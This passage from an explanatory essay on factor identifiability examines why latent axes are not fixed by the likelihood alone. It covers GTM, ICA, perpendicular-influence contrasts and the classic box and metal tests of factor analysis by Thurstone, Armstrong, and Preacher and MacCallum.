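where R(r) is a rotation whose angle depends on r and falls to zero before the edge. One suitable angle is 80(1 − 4r²)² degrees for r below 0.5, and zero beyond that. The point (0.75, 0.5) has r = 0.25, so it turns by 45 degrees and lands at (0.68, 0.68). Points near the centre turn by almost 80 degrees, and the corners don't move.

T preserves area because it turns each thin ring around the disc's centre as a whole, without changing the ring's width or length. In polar coordinates, T adds an angle α(r) to θ and leaves r unchanged, and the Jacobian determinant of this map is 1. Points spread evenly over the square therefore stay evenly spread after the twist.

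Suppose the coordinates of the square are length and width, and y(u) is the sheet that gives the predicted measurements. Replace it with

y′(x) = y(T⁻¹(x))

The new sheet occupies the same place in the data space, with the same probability on each part and the same noise around it. Only the coordinate lines drawn on the sheet have changed. Both models give every data set the same likelihood, including data not used for fitting, so cross-validation can't distinguish between them.

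The harm a twist does depends on its shape. Under the gentle twist above, each axis has a correlation of 0.96 with its own factor over the whole square, even though the axes are badly wrong near the centre. A harsher twist could rotate almost the whole disc by 90 degrees, with the angle dropping to zero within a thin ring at the edge. Each axis's correlation with its own factor would then fall to about 0.41, and its correlation with the other factor would rise to about 0.59 in absolute value.

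### What holds a real map in place

A fitted GTM has much less freedom than this. Any rotation leaves a round Gaussian unchanged, but rotating a square by 45 degrees pushes its corners outside the original outline. Only eight rigid movements map a square onto itself: rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four reflections. These just reorder or flip the axes, which is harmless.

Any other change that preserves the uniform distribution must distort the square somewhere. Buchholz and colleagues cite a theorem that a smooth map whose Jacobian is a rotation or reflection at every point must be one fixed rotation or reflection, plus a shift. At r = 0.25, for example, the gentle twist stretches the square locally by a factor of 1.65 in one direction and squeezes it to 0.61 times its original length in the perpendicular direction.

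GTM can reproduce such distortions only as far as its basis functions allow. Its likelihood is a sum over equally weighted nodes, so swapping the centres of any two nodes doesn't change it. If every centre could move freely, a 20-by-20 grid could be shuffled into any order and fit equally well. In Svensén's oil-pipeline model, however, each measurement's values at all 400 nodes are a weighted sum of 81 bumps, two coordinates and a constant. That is too few weights to reproduce most shuffles, and the bumps are too broad to follow the sharp turn in the thin ring of the harsh twist. A twisted version within the same model therefore usually fits somewhat worse, though adding narrower bumps reduces the difference.

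Using few basis functions doesn't determine the axes when the data are round. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance produce a circular cloud. If a GTM with weights W fits the cloud, rotating its sheet in the data space by R gives a GTM with weights RW. The new model has the same basis functions, and its weights have the same total size, so a penalty on large weights is the same for both models. Because the cloud looks the same from every direction, the rotated sheet fits just as well, but its axes point in new directions. Buchholz and colleagues find a similar exception within a much more restricted class of mappings and treat it as a special case. An exactly round cloud is unusual, but in a nearly round one the differences in likelihood may be too small to detect in a modest sample.

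Fitting the model repeatedly from different initializations is a partial check on whether the data determine the axes. If the runs reach almost the same likelihood with different axes, the data don't determine them. Agreement between runs that all start from PCA is weak evidence that the data do, because it may result from the shared initialization.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a method that recovers the factors of every possible data source from the distribution of the data alone. Locatello and colleagues say this needn't make recovery "an impossible endeavour in practice", because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. A method needs a preference that selects one solution from the many that fit equally well, and that solution has to be the right one for the kind of data being modelled. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models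 to examine how well existing preferences work on images.

Zhang and Chan, in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, propose one such preference, which is to choose the solution whose mapping is closest to linear. If length and width generate a flat sheet, this rule rejects the twisted axes. If the real factors were the twisted coordinates, the data would look identical and the rule would wrongly choose length and width again. The likelihood would be the same in both cases, so the argument for the axes depends entirely on whether nearly linear mappings are plausible for the data.

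Results that appear to contradict Locatello's theorem also add assumptions. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) present *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised recovery is impossible. They prove that the axes are identifiable if different factors change the measurements in perpendicular directions and some further conditions hold. Both results can be true because the theorem allows mappings that break those conditions.

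## Assumptions that fix the axes

The assumptions that can fix the axes are about either how the factors vary or how they affect the measurements. A method that relies on a false assumption returns axes that look as definite as the correct ones.

### Factors that leave some measurements alone

Thurstone assumed that many loadings are zero. Under the resulting criterion, called simple structure, factor analysts choose the rotation with the most loadings at or near zero from among those that fit equally well. For example, with two length gauges and two width gauges, four of the eight loadings are zero when the axes are length and width, but none are zero when the axes are rotated 45 degrees into mixtures of the two.

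*Identifiable and interpretable nonparametric factor analysis* (Xu, Winter and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter assumption, that each underlying quantity has an anchor, which is a measurement that depends on that quantity alone. Anchors make the latent variables and loadings identifiable up to rotation and scaling, and a step after fitting chooses the rotation. Analysts usually don't know which measurements are anchors, so Xu and colleagues construct substitutes with diffusion maps, which reduce the data to a few curved coordinates, and add these to the data. The substitutes are themselves axes learned without labels, so the model can inherit any mixing of factors in them.

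Simple structure does not hold for a factor that affects every measurement. All five measurements of Svensén's crabs increase with body size, and Spearman's general intelligence is supposed to affect every mental test. The simple-structure criterion disfavors axes on which every measurement has a high loading, so it tends to split such a factor across several axes.

When the mapping from latents to measurements is nonlinear, the sparsity assumption applies to its Jacobian, so moving along one latent axis leaves some measurements unchanged. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) cites earlier proofs that use this assumption, by Moran and colleagues for VAEs with sparse decoders and by Zheng and colleagues for more general nonlinear mappings.

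Sparsity can favour different axes depending on the measurements. Suppose each box has three measurements: length, width and base area. If the axes are length and width, changing the length affects the length and area readings, and changing the width affects the width and area readings, so the Jacobian has four nonzero entries. If the axes are width and area, changing the area at a fixed width affects the length and area readings, and changing the width at a fixed area affects the length and width readings. This also gives four entries, so the two sets of axes are equally sparse. Adding a second length gauge and a second width gauge gives six entries for length and width and seven for width and area, so length and width are sparser. Duplicating the width and area gauges instead gives seven entries for length and width and six for width and area, so width and area are sparser.

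Matthes and colleagues treat sparsity as one of a family of criteria they call mechanistic independence. These criteria define factors by how they act on the measurements, so the factors may be correlated in almost any way. Under each criterion and some technical conditions, the data determine each factor up to an invertible transformation of that factor. A factor can span several coordinates, such as the position and colour of one object, if the criterion can't split it further. The data then don't determine the individual axes within that factor.

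| Criterion | When it fails for objects in an image |
|---|---|
| No two factors affect the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| The image is a sum of parts, one for each factor | Mostly the same cases, though it allows transparency if colours add exactly |
| No factor's pixels all lie among another's | For example, an object is visible only through its reflection |
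| The true factors give the sparsest possible Jacobian | For one-coordinate factors, only if they share half or more of their pixels |

The length and width of a box violate the additive criterion, because an extra centimetre of length adds more area to a wide box than to a narrow one. The sparsest-Jacobian criterion is more tolerant, but Matthes and colleagues say optimising it directly is intractable. They tested a substitute penalty on synthetic data in which two, three or five groups of latent variables affected overlapping sets of measurements. The penalty worked when the overlap was small, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

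### Factors that vary independently

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the distribution of the factors to fix the axes. The linear version assumes that the measurements are x = As, where the entries of s are the factors, which are independent, and A is an invertible matrix. If at most one factor is Gaussian, the data determine s up to the order, sign and scale of its entries. Buchholz and colleagues attribute this result to Comon's 1994 paper on ICA.

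Two evenly spread factors show why. Suppose l and w are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the mixtures are again a = (l + w)/√2 and b = (l − w)/√2. These mixtures are uncorrelated but not independent. When a is at its maximum of √2, l and w must both be 1, so b must be 0, but when a is 0, b can be anything from −√2 to √2. An analyst who requires independent axes will therefore reject a and b. If l and w were Gaussian with equal variance, the cloud of points would be round and a and b would also be independent, so the analyst could not reject them on that basis. If only one factor is Gaussian, the axes can still be identified, because two mixtures of the same independent variables can be independent only if all those variables are Gaussian.

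Linear ICA fails when the factors people care about are correlated, such as length and width when long boxes tend to be wide. It also fails when the mapping from factors to data is nonlinear. In that case, independence alone isn't enough to recover the factors, because an analyst can construct independent axes from any data.

Side information can help in both the Gaussian and the curved case. Suppose length and width are independent Gaussians at each of two factories. At the first factory, both have variance 1, so a and b are also independent. At the second, length has variance 4 and width has variance 1, which gives a and b a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who knows which factory made each box, but not its length, can rule out a and b by requiring axes that are independent within both factories.

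In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues applied this idea to VAEs with nonlinear mappings. Their model, the identifiable VAE, lets the distribution of the latent variables depend on an observed label, such as a class or a time, and assumes the variables are independent given that label. If the distribution differs enough between labels, the data determine the axes. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) lists similar results for data with a second, noisy view of each example.

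The label doesn't have to name any factor, so recording it takes much less work than labelling lengths. But the assumption that length and width are independent within each factory is false if a factory's longer boxes tend to be wider. Knowing the factory also doesn't help to separate length from width if both are Gaussian and their variances change by the same proportion from one factory to the next.

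### Factors that act at right angles

For data without labels, Gresele and colleagues assume that different sources influence the measurements in unrelated ways. Their example is several people talking at once in a room with several microphones. Each person's position determines how their voice reaches the microphones, and nobody has coordinated the positions. Gresele and colleagues formalise the assumption by requiring the columns of the Jacobian, one for each source, to be perpendicular. One motivation is that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

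As with a GTM map, the magnification equals the product of the columns' lengths only when the columns are perpendicular. Gresele and colleagues use the gap between the two quantities as a score, which they call the contrast:

c(s) = Σ_i ln‖∂f/∂s_i‖ − ln|det J|

The function f maps sources to measurements. When there are as many measurements as sources, |det J| is the factor by which f scales volume near a point. The contrast is zero only where the columns of J are perpendicular. Reordering, flipping or stretching the axes doesn't change whether the contrast is zero.

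The contrast can distinguish some models that have the same likelihood. Suppose changes in length and width move the measurements in perpendicular directions and at equal, constant rates, so the contrast is zero everywhere. The gentle twist from the previous section leaves the likelihood unchanged, but at the map position (0.68, 0.68) the twisted axes move the measurements in directions only about 61 degrees apart, and the contrast is 0.13.

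Gresele and colleagues proved that the percentile axes of Darmois's construction always have a positive average contrast if at least two of the measurements depend on each other. They also trained networks, with and without a penalty on the contrast, on data with five and seven sources. Most models fitted the data well either way, but those trained with the penalty came closer to the true sources. They did not prove that perpendicularity and independence always determine the axes.

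Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for conformal mappings, which preserve all angles, under mild conditions on the sources. For mappings whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns in general, they proved only a weaker, local form and left the full question open. Also requiring the columns to have length one is too restrictive when there are as many measurements as latent variables, because it allows only rigid movements, as Hyvärinen and colleagues also show. With more measurements than latent variables, such a mapping can still bend a sheet without stretching it, as in the Swiss roll.

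### Removing the need for independence

Simon and colleagues keep perpendicular influence but replace statistical independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values can occur. They argue that independence is a poor definition of a concept, since hair length and gender are distinct concepts but statistically related. More exactly, their requirement is that the possible latent positions fill a box once the analyst has stretched each axis suitably. For example, altitude and temperature may be correlated as long as high places can also be warm, as in a heated room on a mountain.

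The other change is a condition on joint variation. Take two models that satisfy the assumptions and predict the same data. At each data point, each model has a set of perpendicular directions in which its axes move the measurements, and some rotation or reflection R turns one set into the other. The condition is that if R's derivatives of every order are zero at a point when the latent coordinates change one at a time, they are also zero when the coordinates change together. A rotation by the angle u₁u₂ would violate this at the origin, because the angle stays at zero along either axis but becomes nonzero when both coordinates change. Simon and colleagues argue that such an effect would belong to a group of factors but to no single one, so the factors wouldn't be separate mechanisms.

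The proof shows what each condition contributes:

- After stretching, the latent positions of both models fill a cube. The function that converts one model's positions into the other's has to send corners to corners and edges to edges.
- Perpendicularity then forces the two models' axes to agree along every edge, apart from order and direction. So at a corner, changing any single coordinate leaves R unchanged.
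- The joint-variation condition extends this to changing several coordinates at once.
- The theorem assumes mappings so smooth that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere, so the agreement spreads from the corner to the whole cube.

The joint-variation condition is therefore essential to the proof, but it is hard to check because it restricts pairs of models and an analyst normally has only one.

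### A ball on a field

Simon and colleagues use the position of a ball on a field to show why perpendicularity isn't enough to fix the axes. One description gives the ball's position along and across the field, x and y. Another gives its distance r and direction θ from a fixed point, so that x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. Changing r moves the ball in the direction (cos θ, sin θ), and changing θ moves it in the direction (−sin θ, cos θ). These directions are perpendicular at every point, as are the directions for x and y, so both descriptions have zero contrast.

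If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent, but its distance r and direction θ from the centre aren't, so requiring independence favours x and y. If the ball instead spends most of its time near two opposite corners, x and y become dependent, but every combination of them can still occur. Some combinations of r and θ can't occur, because on a field of 100 by 60 metres a ball 58 metres from the centre has to be near a corner, while a ball 10 metres from the centre can lie in any direction. Requiring that all combinations occur therefore still favours x and y.

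A field of a different shape can reverse the result. A discus lands in a fan-shaped area in front of the thrower. If the throws cover every distance from 20 to 80 metres in every permitted direction, all combinations of distance r and direction θ occur, but not all combinations of x and y. The method should then return distance and direction. These happen to be the natural factors for a discus throw, but the method returns them because of the outline of the data, which won't always match the factors people care about. A goalkeeper on a rectangular pitch, for example, may care most about the ball's distance and direction from the goal.

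Gresele and colleagues mention a case in which perpendicularity and independence together are not enough to fix the axes. If the ball's positions form a round Gaussian cloud centred on the fixed point, x and y are independent, but so are r and θ. Simon and colleagues' theorem for independent factors excludes such cases by allowing at most one Gaussian factor and requiring every factor to keep having an effect when another reaches the end of its range. r and θ violate the second condition because direction has no effect at a distance of zero.

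Matthes and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that perpendicular influence does not determine the axes without an assumption about the distribution of the latent variables. Even mappings that preserve all distances determine the axes only up to an affine transformation, which can include a rotation. The condition on combinations is also an assumption about the distribution, but for factors with bounded ranges it is weaker than independence.

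### The simulation with 720 models

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were independent and uniform in half of the settings and strongly dependent in the other half, where the researchers mixed in some uniformly distributed points so that every combination could occur. The mapping from factors to measurements was either conformal or a more general function whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns. Each data set had 10,000 points and as many measurements as factors.

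The models were residual flows, which are invertible neural networks that add a small correction to their input at each layer. Simon and colleagues trained each model either on likelihood alone or on likelihood with a penalty on the contrast. They did 30 runs for each of the 24 combinations of settings, for a total of 720 models.

All the models fitted the data about equally well. The unconstrained flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while the constrained ones mostly recovered them, whether the factors were independent or dependent. One comparison with six independent factors used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between factors and axes under the best one-to-one pairing. The MCC was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it, about what an even mixture of length and width would give.

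Recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the latent space folding onto itself. A folded model can have a high likelihood and look right in each small region while its overall shape is wrong. They also describe an extra penalty that uses some prior knowledge of the data's expected range to keep points near the edge within it. The paper doesn't specify which runs included this penalty, so the results may depend partly on information that an analyst with real data would lack.

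### Do real factors act at right angles?

Simon and colleagues built the simulated data so that the factors acted at right angles and occurred in all combinations. The experiment is good evidence that training can find the axes when these assumptions hold, but not that the factors people care about satisfy them. Simon and colleagues regard perpendicularity as part of the definition of a meaningful concept, rather than as an empirical property to verify in a data set.

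That definition excludes the length and width of a box when someone also measures its base area. With l and w in metres, a small increase in length changes the three measurements at the rates (1, 0, w), and a small increase in width changes them at the rates (0, 1, l). The dot product of these vectors is lw, which is never zero for a real box. The two directions are 60 degrees apart for a 1 metre by 1 metre box and 37 degrees apart for a 2 metre by 2 metre box.

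Perpendicular axes do exist for these boxes. One pair is

p = asinh(l) + asinh(w) and q = asinh(l) − asinh(w)

where asinh is a function that always rises. These are curved versions of "overall size" and "elongation". But if length and width each range freely between 1 and 2 metres, the pair fails the other requirement, because the largest size can occur only with zero elongation. In fact, no axes can satisfy both requirements here. They would have to run along the edges of the sheet of data, and those edges meet at 60 degrees in one corner. The theorem doesn't apply to these boxes, so it can't predict which axes a flow with the penalty would return.

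The angle also depends on the units. If the analyst records the edges of the 1-metre box in centimetres but keeps its area in square metres, the derivatives of the area shrink to 0.01 and the angle becomes almost exactly 90 degrees. Length and width are still the same properties of the box, so changing the units should not make them separate concepts.

Pixels all share one unit, so images avoid this problem. Moving a round spot horizontally and moving it vertically change the image in perpendicular directions, because the products of the two changes at each pixel sum to zero. But brightening a lamp and lightening the wall it shines on are not perpendicular changes, because both brighten the same pixels. Simon and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who in 2021 used a perpendicularity penalty to separate factors in image generation. That supports the penalty as a useful preference, but it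 doesn't show that every factor in an image satisfies it.

Gresele and colleagues also examined data that broke the assumption. They generated measurements from five sources with random networks of two, three and four layers. The contrast of the true mapping grew with the number of layers but was still typically lower than that of the percentile axes. Choosing the mapping with lower contrast can therefore help avoid the percentile axes even when the true contrast isn't zero, though other wrong mappings might have a lower contrast than the true one.

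The requirement that all combinations occur can also fail because of how the factors are defined. Many people call the longer side of a box its length, and by that definition no box is wider than it is long. Half of the combinations of length and width are therefore missing, and stretching the two axes separately can't turn the resulting triangle into a square.

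## Building a test in which the true factors are known

An analyst with real data can rarely check whether the factors act at right angles or occur in every combination. Preacher and MacCallum compared PCA with factor analysis on 24 mental tests that 145 schoolchildren took in the 1930s. They preferred factor analysis because its small loadings were closer to zero and its axes resembled those in earlier reports on the same tests. Nobody knows which abilities produced the scores, so the axes could meet both criteria and still be wrong.

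A test with known factors avoids this problem. The tester chooses the factors, generates measurements that depend on them, and gives the method only the measurements. After the fit, the tester compares the axes with the factors. The factors must stay hidden during every choice that shapes the axes, including the number of axes, the rotation and the settings. A tester who tries several rotations and keeps the one that looks most like length and width has used the known factors to choose the axes.

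Psychologists first built such tests around everyday objects, because the true relations are known from geometry and physics. Thurstone used boxes in 1940. In 1962, Cattell and Dickman used balls to argue that axes must be allowed to correlate, and Cattell and Sullivan used cups of coffee.

### Thurstone's boxes

Thurstone invented the length x, width y and height z of 20 boxes and computed 20 measurements from them. R Documentation's *Factor Pattern and Factor Correlations for Thurstone's 20 hypothetical box attributes* lists the measurements. Nine are the square, logarithm and exponential of each dimension. Nine more depend on two dimensions, such as the base area xy and the perimeter 2x + 2y. The other two, the volume and the internal diagonal, depend on all three.

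Thurstone extracted three axes with the centroid method, a relative of PCA that can be calculated by hand and that runs the first axis through the average of the measurements. None of the three matched a dimension of the boxes. This is unsurprising, since the list of measurements treats x, y and z alike, so its average is close to overall size. He then rotated the axes to simple structure, and the new axes were easy to identify as length, width and height.

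The measurements suited the method because 18 of the 20 leave out at least one dimension, so the true axes have many loadings near zero. The nonlinear formulas mattered little because a curve can be nearly straight over a short range. If lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common, length has a correlation of 0.98 with both its square and its logarithm, and 0.93 with its exponential.

Thurstone's second version, from 1947, used 30 boxes and 26 measurements. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, calls these boxes hypothetical too, but R Documentation's *R matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* quotes Thurstone as saying that his laboratory had measured real ones. Thurstone again recovered the three dimensions by rotating the axes by hand. But varimax, which keeps the axes uncorrelated, and direct quartimin, which lets them correlate,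 are the two best-known automatic methods, and both fail on the same data.

Browne blames the way the measurements mix factors, not their curvature. Only three of the 26 measurements, x, y and z themselves, depend on a single dimension, compared with nine of 20 in the first version. He adds that Rozeboom constructed data with similar problems and no curvature.

The quartimin criterion multiplies each measurement's squared loadings on every pair of axes, adds up the products, and selects the rotation with the smallest total. The total is zero only if no measurement has nonzero loadings on more than one axis, which is far stricter than Thurstone's requirement of at least one zero loading per measurement.

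Suppose length and width are uncorrelated, and the measurements are one length gauge, one width gauge and three area gauges that depend equally on both. When the axes are length and width, each area gauge has squared loadings of 0.5 and 0.5 and adds their product, 0.25, to the total, making 0.75. Turning the axes by 45 degrees aligns one of them with the area gauges, which then add nothing. The length and width gauges now add 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5. The criterion selects the axes with the lower total, which here are the mixed ones. With only one area gauge, it would select length and width, because their total would be 0.25 and the mixed axes' total would still be 0.5.

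Cureton and Mulaik proposed giving less weight to measurements that depend on several factors. The true loadings are unknown before rotation, so their method estimates how much each measurement mixes the factors. It rescales the measurement's loadings so that their squares add to one, then looks at the loading on the first principal axis. With two factors, this loading should be near 0.71 for a measurement of one factor and near 1 for an equal mixture. The weight falls from 1 to 0 as the loading rises from 0.71 to 1. In the example, this removes the three area gauges, and the rotation then recovers the true axes. The method assumes that a measurement's sizeable loadings can all have the same sign, and that the measurements are spread fairly evenly between the axes.

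The R help page runs varimax on the 26 measurements without these weights and then with them, to reveal the underlying structure. This is a reasonable demonstration of the remedy, but it would be weaker as a test, because someone who adds the weights after seeing varimax fail already knows which result to look for. Thurstone's hand rotation raises the same doubt. Browne points out that an analyst rotating by hand could use background knowledge at every step, and Thurstone knew the dimensions of his boxes.

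### Armstrong's metals

In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) knew the factors but left the search for them to Tom Swift, a fictional operations researcher who knows no geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift has 63 boxes, seven in each of nine metals from aluminium to gold. The factors he should find are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

Swift kept the three principal components with eigenvalues above 1, meaning that each explained more variance than a single measurement does. Together they explained 90.7 per cent of the variance. He rotated them while keeping them uncorrelated and interpreted only loadings above 0.7. He identified the axes as "intensity", which combined density and cost, "shortness" and, loosely, "compactness". The loadings for compactness were 0.94 for thickness, 0.93 for volume, 0.86 for surface area, 0.74 for width,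 0.72 for weight and 0.70 for total edge length. In Armstrong's table, the loadings on both size axes are negative, so small boxes score high and "shortness" was the right name for the axis as computed. Preacher and MacCallum reprinted the loadings without the signs.

Keeping a fourth component, with an eigenvalue of 0.55, changed the result a great deal. Thickness, width and length now loaded on separate axes, at 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99 respectively. Density and cost still shared the fourth axis. A fifth component had no loading above 0.7.

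Armstrong accepted that the four-axis result looks reasonable to readers who know how the boxes were made. But he objected that Swift, who didn't know, had no grounds for preferring four axes to three. Swift couldn't use the share of variance explained to choose between them, since three wrong axes had already accounted for 90.7 per cent.

Swift instead asked for more data. His staff added nine properties of the metals, including hardness, melting point, reflectivity and tensile strength. Five components explained almost 90 per cent of the variance in the 20 measurements, and Swift named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Thickness and width again loaded on one component, at 0.92 and 0.80. The extension is also a poorer test than the original because there is no complete list of true factors to compare with the five components. Armstrong took the metals'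 physical properties from a handbook, and no formula derives melting point or hardness from the original five quantities.

### What Preacher and MacCallum recovered

Preacher and MacCallum replied that six choices had caused the failure. Swift used PCA instead of factor analysis, kept only components with eigenvalues above 1, required uncorrelated axes and ignored loadings below 0.7. He also included only one measurement of cost per pound, and many of his other measurements were nonlinear functions of the factors.

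They couldn't obtain Swift's data, so they used a correlation matrix that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker had generated for the same 11 measurements by similar rules. Repeating Swift's analysis on this matrix gave nearly the same three axes. They then changed the analysis but kept all 11 measurements as they were, so their repair addressed the first four criticisms but not the last two.

To choose the number of axes, they plotted the eigenvalues after removing an estimate of the variance unique to each measurement. The first five were 6.85, 1.65, 1.08, 0.52 and 0.09, with a clear drop after the fourth. Parallel analysis, which keeps only eigenvalues larger than random data would produce, also gave four. They fitted four factors and rotated them with direct quartimin. The table lists each basic measurement's largest loading and then its second largest, ignoring signs, in all three analyses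 of Tucker's matrix.

| Measurement | Three components | Four components | Four correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.95 / 0.09 | 0.96 / 0.17 | 1.06 / 0.10 |
| Width | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.38 | 1.02 / 0.12 |
| Length | 0.95 / 0.06 | 0.99 / 0.13 | 1.06 / 0.08 |
| Density | 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Cost per pound | 0.91 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.03 |

Loadings can exceed 1 when axes correlate. In the last column, thickness, width and length each have their own axis, but density and cost share one, so the repaired analysis recovered three of the five factors. Preacher and MacCallum also tried five axes. The extra one had modest loadings of between 0.2 and 0.4 on volume, weight and two of the areas, and they dropped it.

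Most of the improvement came from the fourth axis, which Swift's own four-component analysis already had. Letting the axes correlate then reduced width's second loading from 0.38 to 0.12. But part of the overlap now appears as a correlation of 0.65 between the thickness and width axes, and the width measurement still correlates at about 0.64 with the thickness axis.

Factor analysis could not have found the fifth factor, cost per pound. The method explains only the variation that measurements share, and any variation in cost per pound that is unrelated to density appears in a single measurement, so the method treats it as noise. Preacher and MacCallum say that a factor needs at least two measurements and preferably more. Adding the total price of each box, which is weight times cost per pound, would have provided a second measurement that reflects cost per pound.

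### How the choice of boxes affects the result

Armstrong's failure and Preacher and MacCallum's partial success both depend on the boxes used. Armstrong drew thickness and width from the whole numbers 1 to 4 and length from 1 to 6, but required width to be at least thickness and length to be at least width. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes this way, the correlation was 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. A method that requires uncorrelated axes can't match all three dimensions exactly, so it does worse than it would on boxes with independent dimensions. Correlated factors can also make a method look better. An axis that matches width perfectly has a correlation of 0.60 with thickness, and a careless comparison could count that as partial recovery of thickness.

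Armstrong's rules also allow only 40 of the 96 possible combinations of thickness, width and length. Surface area and volume had a correlation of 0.969 in his data, and Armstrong warned that someone might conclude they measure the same thing. A cube with edges of 2 has a surface area of 24 and a volume of 8. A slab 0.1 thick and about 3.4 on each side has the same surface area but a volume of only 1.1. No such slab could occur in the test, so a model that confused area with volume would be penalized very little. Makers of synthetic image sets usually prevent such gaps by rendering every combination of the chosen factors.

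Density and cost are separate properties, but they are hard to distinguish here because the 63 boxes are made of only nine metals and so contain only nine pairs of values. Their loadings in the four-factor analysis imply a correlation of about 0.75. Anyone judging whether a method should have separated them has to decide whether the cost factor is the general concept or the pattern of cost in these nine metals.

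Curvature matters more when the factors cover a wider range. The correlation between length and its exponential drops from 0.93 to 0.72 if lengths run from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 4. A tester can therefore make a linear method look better by choosing boxes of similar size. Transforming the measurements can have the same effect, since the logarithm of volume is the sum of the logarithms of the three dimensions. But total edge length is already a sum of the dimensions, so taking its logarithm makes it curved.

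Both Thurstone's first test and Tucker's version of the metal boxes leave out measurement error. This makes recovery easier in most respects, but it also hides the main advantage of factor analysis over PCA, its separate term for noise. Preacher and MacCallum note that the two methods give similar results when measurements have little variance of their own. Leaving out error can also make a method unusable. Total edge length is an exact multiple of the sum of thickness, width and length, so the correlation matrix of error-free measurements has a determinant of zero. Maximum-likelihood factor analysis needs the logarithm of that determinant, so Preacher and MacCallum had to use least squares instead.

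The program in R Documentation's *Length, width, and height measurements for Thurstone's 20 boxes* has a setting for reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that isn't error. If surface area and volume each had a reliability of 0.8, their correlation of 0.969 would drop to about 0.78. Running the same boxes at several reliabilities would show how quickly recovery of the true factors deteriorates as reliability falls.

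Factors can also have unequal effects even when the formula treats them equally. Doubling any edge of a box doubles its volume, yet in Preacher and MacCallum's four-factor analysis, volume loaded 0.81 on thickness, 0.17 on width and 0.13 on length. This is partly because thickness varies most relative to its average. Under Armstrong's rules, its standard deviation is about half its average, while length's is about a third. Methods that extract large sources of variance recover a dominant factor more easily and may miss a weak one, so giving every factor the same strength removes one of the difficulties of real data.

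The number of axes can also help or hurt a method. With only three axes, a method can't give each of five factors its own axis. But telling it to use five would supply information that an analyst with real data lacks, so a fair test requires the method to estimate the number.

Bennett proposed estimating the number of factors from rankings alone. If each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, the number of factors limits the orders in which measurements can rank the boxes. Weighted sums of two factors can put four given boxes into at most 12 of the 24 possible orders, so a thirteenth order would mean there are more than two factors. The method is unaffected by monotone transformations, such as squaring a length or taking its logarithm, because they don't change the ranking. It correctly found three factors for Thurstone's hypothetical boxes, but the number of factors does not determine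 the directions of the axes.

### From one demonstration to 54 trials

Any one set of boxes combines all these choices, so its result can't show which of them mattered. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969), in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, describe the box, ball and coffee studies as single demonstrations. They wanted data with a known structure, and they wanted to vary both how well the data fit the method's assumptions and how good the experiment was. So they had a computer generate the correlations instead of measuring objects.

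Each of their matrices describes 20 imaginary measurements and has the form

R = A₁A₁ᵀ + A₂A₂ᵀ + A₃A₃ᵀ

A₁ holds the loadings on the major factors, the ones the experimenter wants to study. A₂ holds the loadings on 180 minor factors, which represent the many small influences that real measurements share. Each minor factor is typically 2 per cent weaker than the one before. A₃ covers whatever is unique to one measurement, including error.

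Tucker and his coauthors varied three properties of their test matrices. Each matrix had either three or seven major factors. These factors accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of each measurement's variance, 20 to 40 per cent, or anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The remaining variance was entirely unique to each measurement, entirely due to minor factors, or split equally between the two. They made three matrices for each of the 18 combinations, 54 in all, but reused the same underlying designs across conditions, so the matrices were not independent trials.

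The last of the three variations isolates factor analysis's assumption that unwanted variance is unique to each measurement. It keeps the total amount of unwanted variance the same and changes only whether measurements share any of it. The factor analysis equation with three or seven latent variables holds exactly when they share none, but not when the unwanted variance comes from minor factors, because measurements then share some of it.

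To score the results, the researchers turned the fitted axes towards each major factor in turn and computed the squared cosine of the angle between the two columns of loadings. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The following values are for the worst-matched factor, averaged over three matrices, when the major factors explained 20 to 40 per cent of the variance and the number of axes was correct:

| Major factors | Unwanted variance all unique | Half and half | All from minor factors |
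|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Seven | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

With 20 measurements, the method works fairly well despite a false assumption when there are three factors, but not when there are seven factors. Tucker and colleagues also graded each condition subjectively, and they gave the condition with the 0.59 a D, the lowest grade they gave.

These scores are generous because the researchers used the true factors to rotate the axes. They measure whether some direction in the fitted space matches a factor, but an analyst who didn't know the factors would still have to find that direction. For the matrices in the D condition, extracting 12 axes instead of seven raised the worst match from 0.59 to 0.77. But this added five surplus dimensions, and the paper does not establish whether any rotation method could separate them from the useful seven without using the true factors.

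Scoring one factor at a time can miss another failure. In one seven-factor matrix, every factor had a direction that matched it at 0.68 or better, but the seven directions spanned fewer than seven dimensions, so no seven separate axes could have followed them. The factors were also very unequal because the program had assigned loadings at random. One factor's squared loadings added up to 1.60 and another's to only 0.16.

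### Data that obey the method's own assumptions

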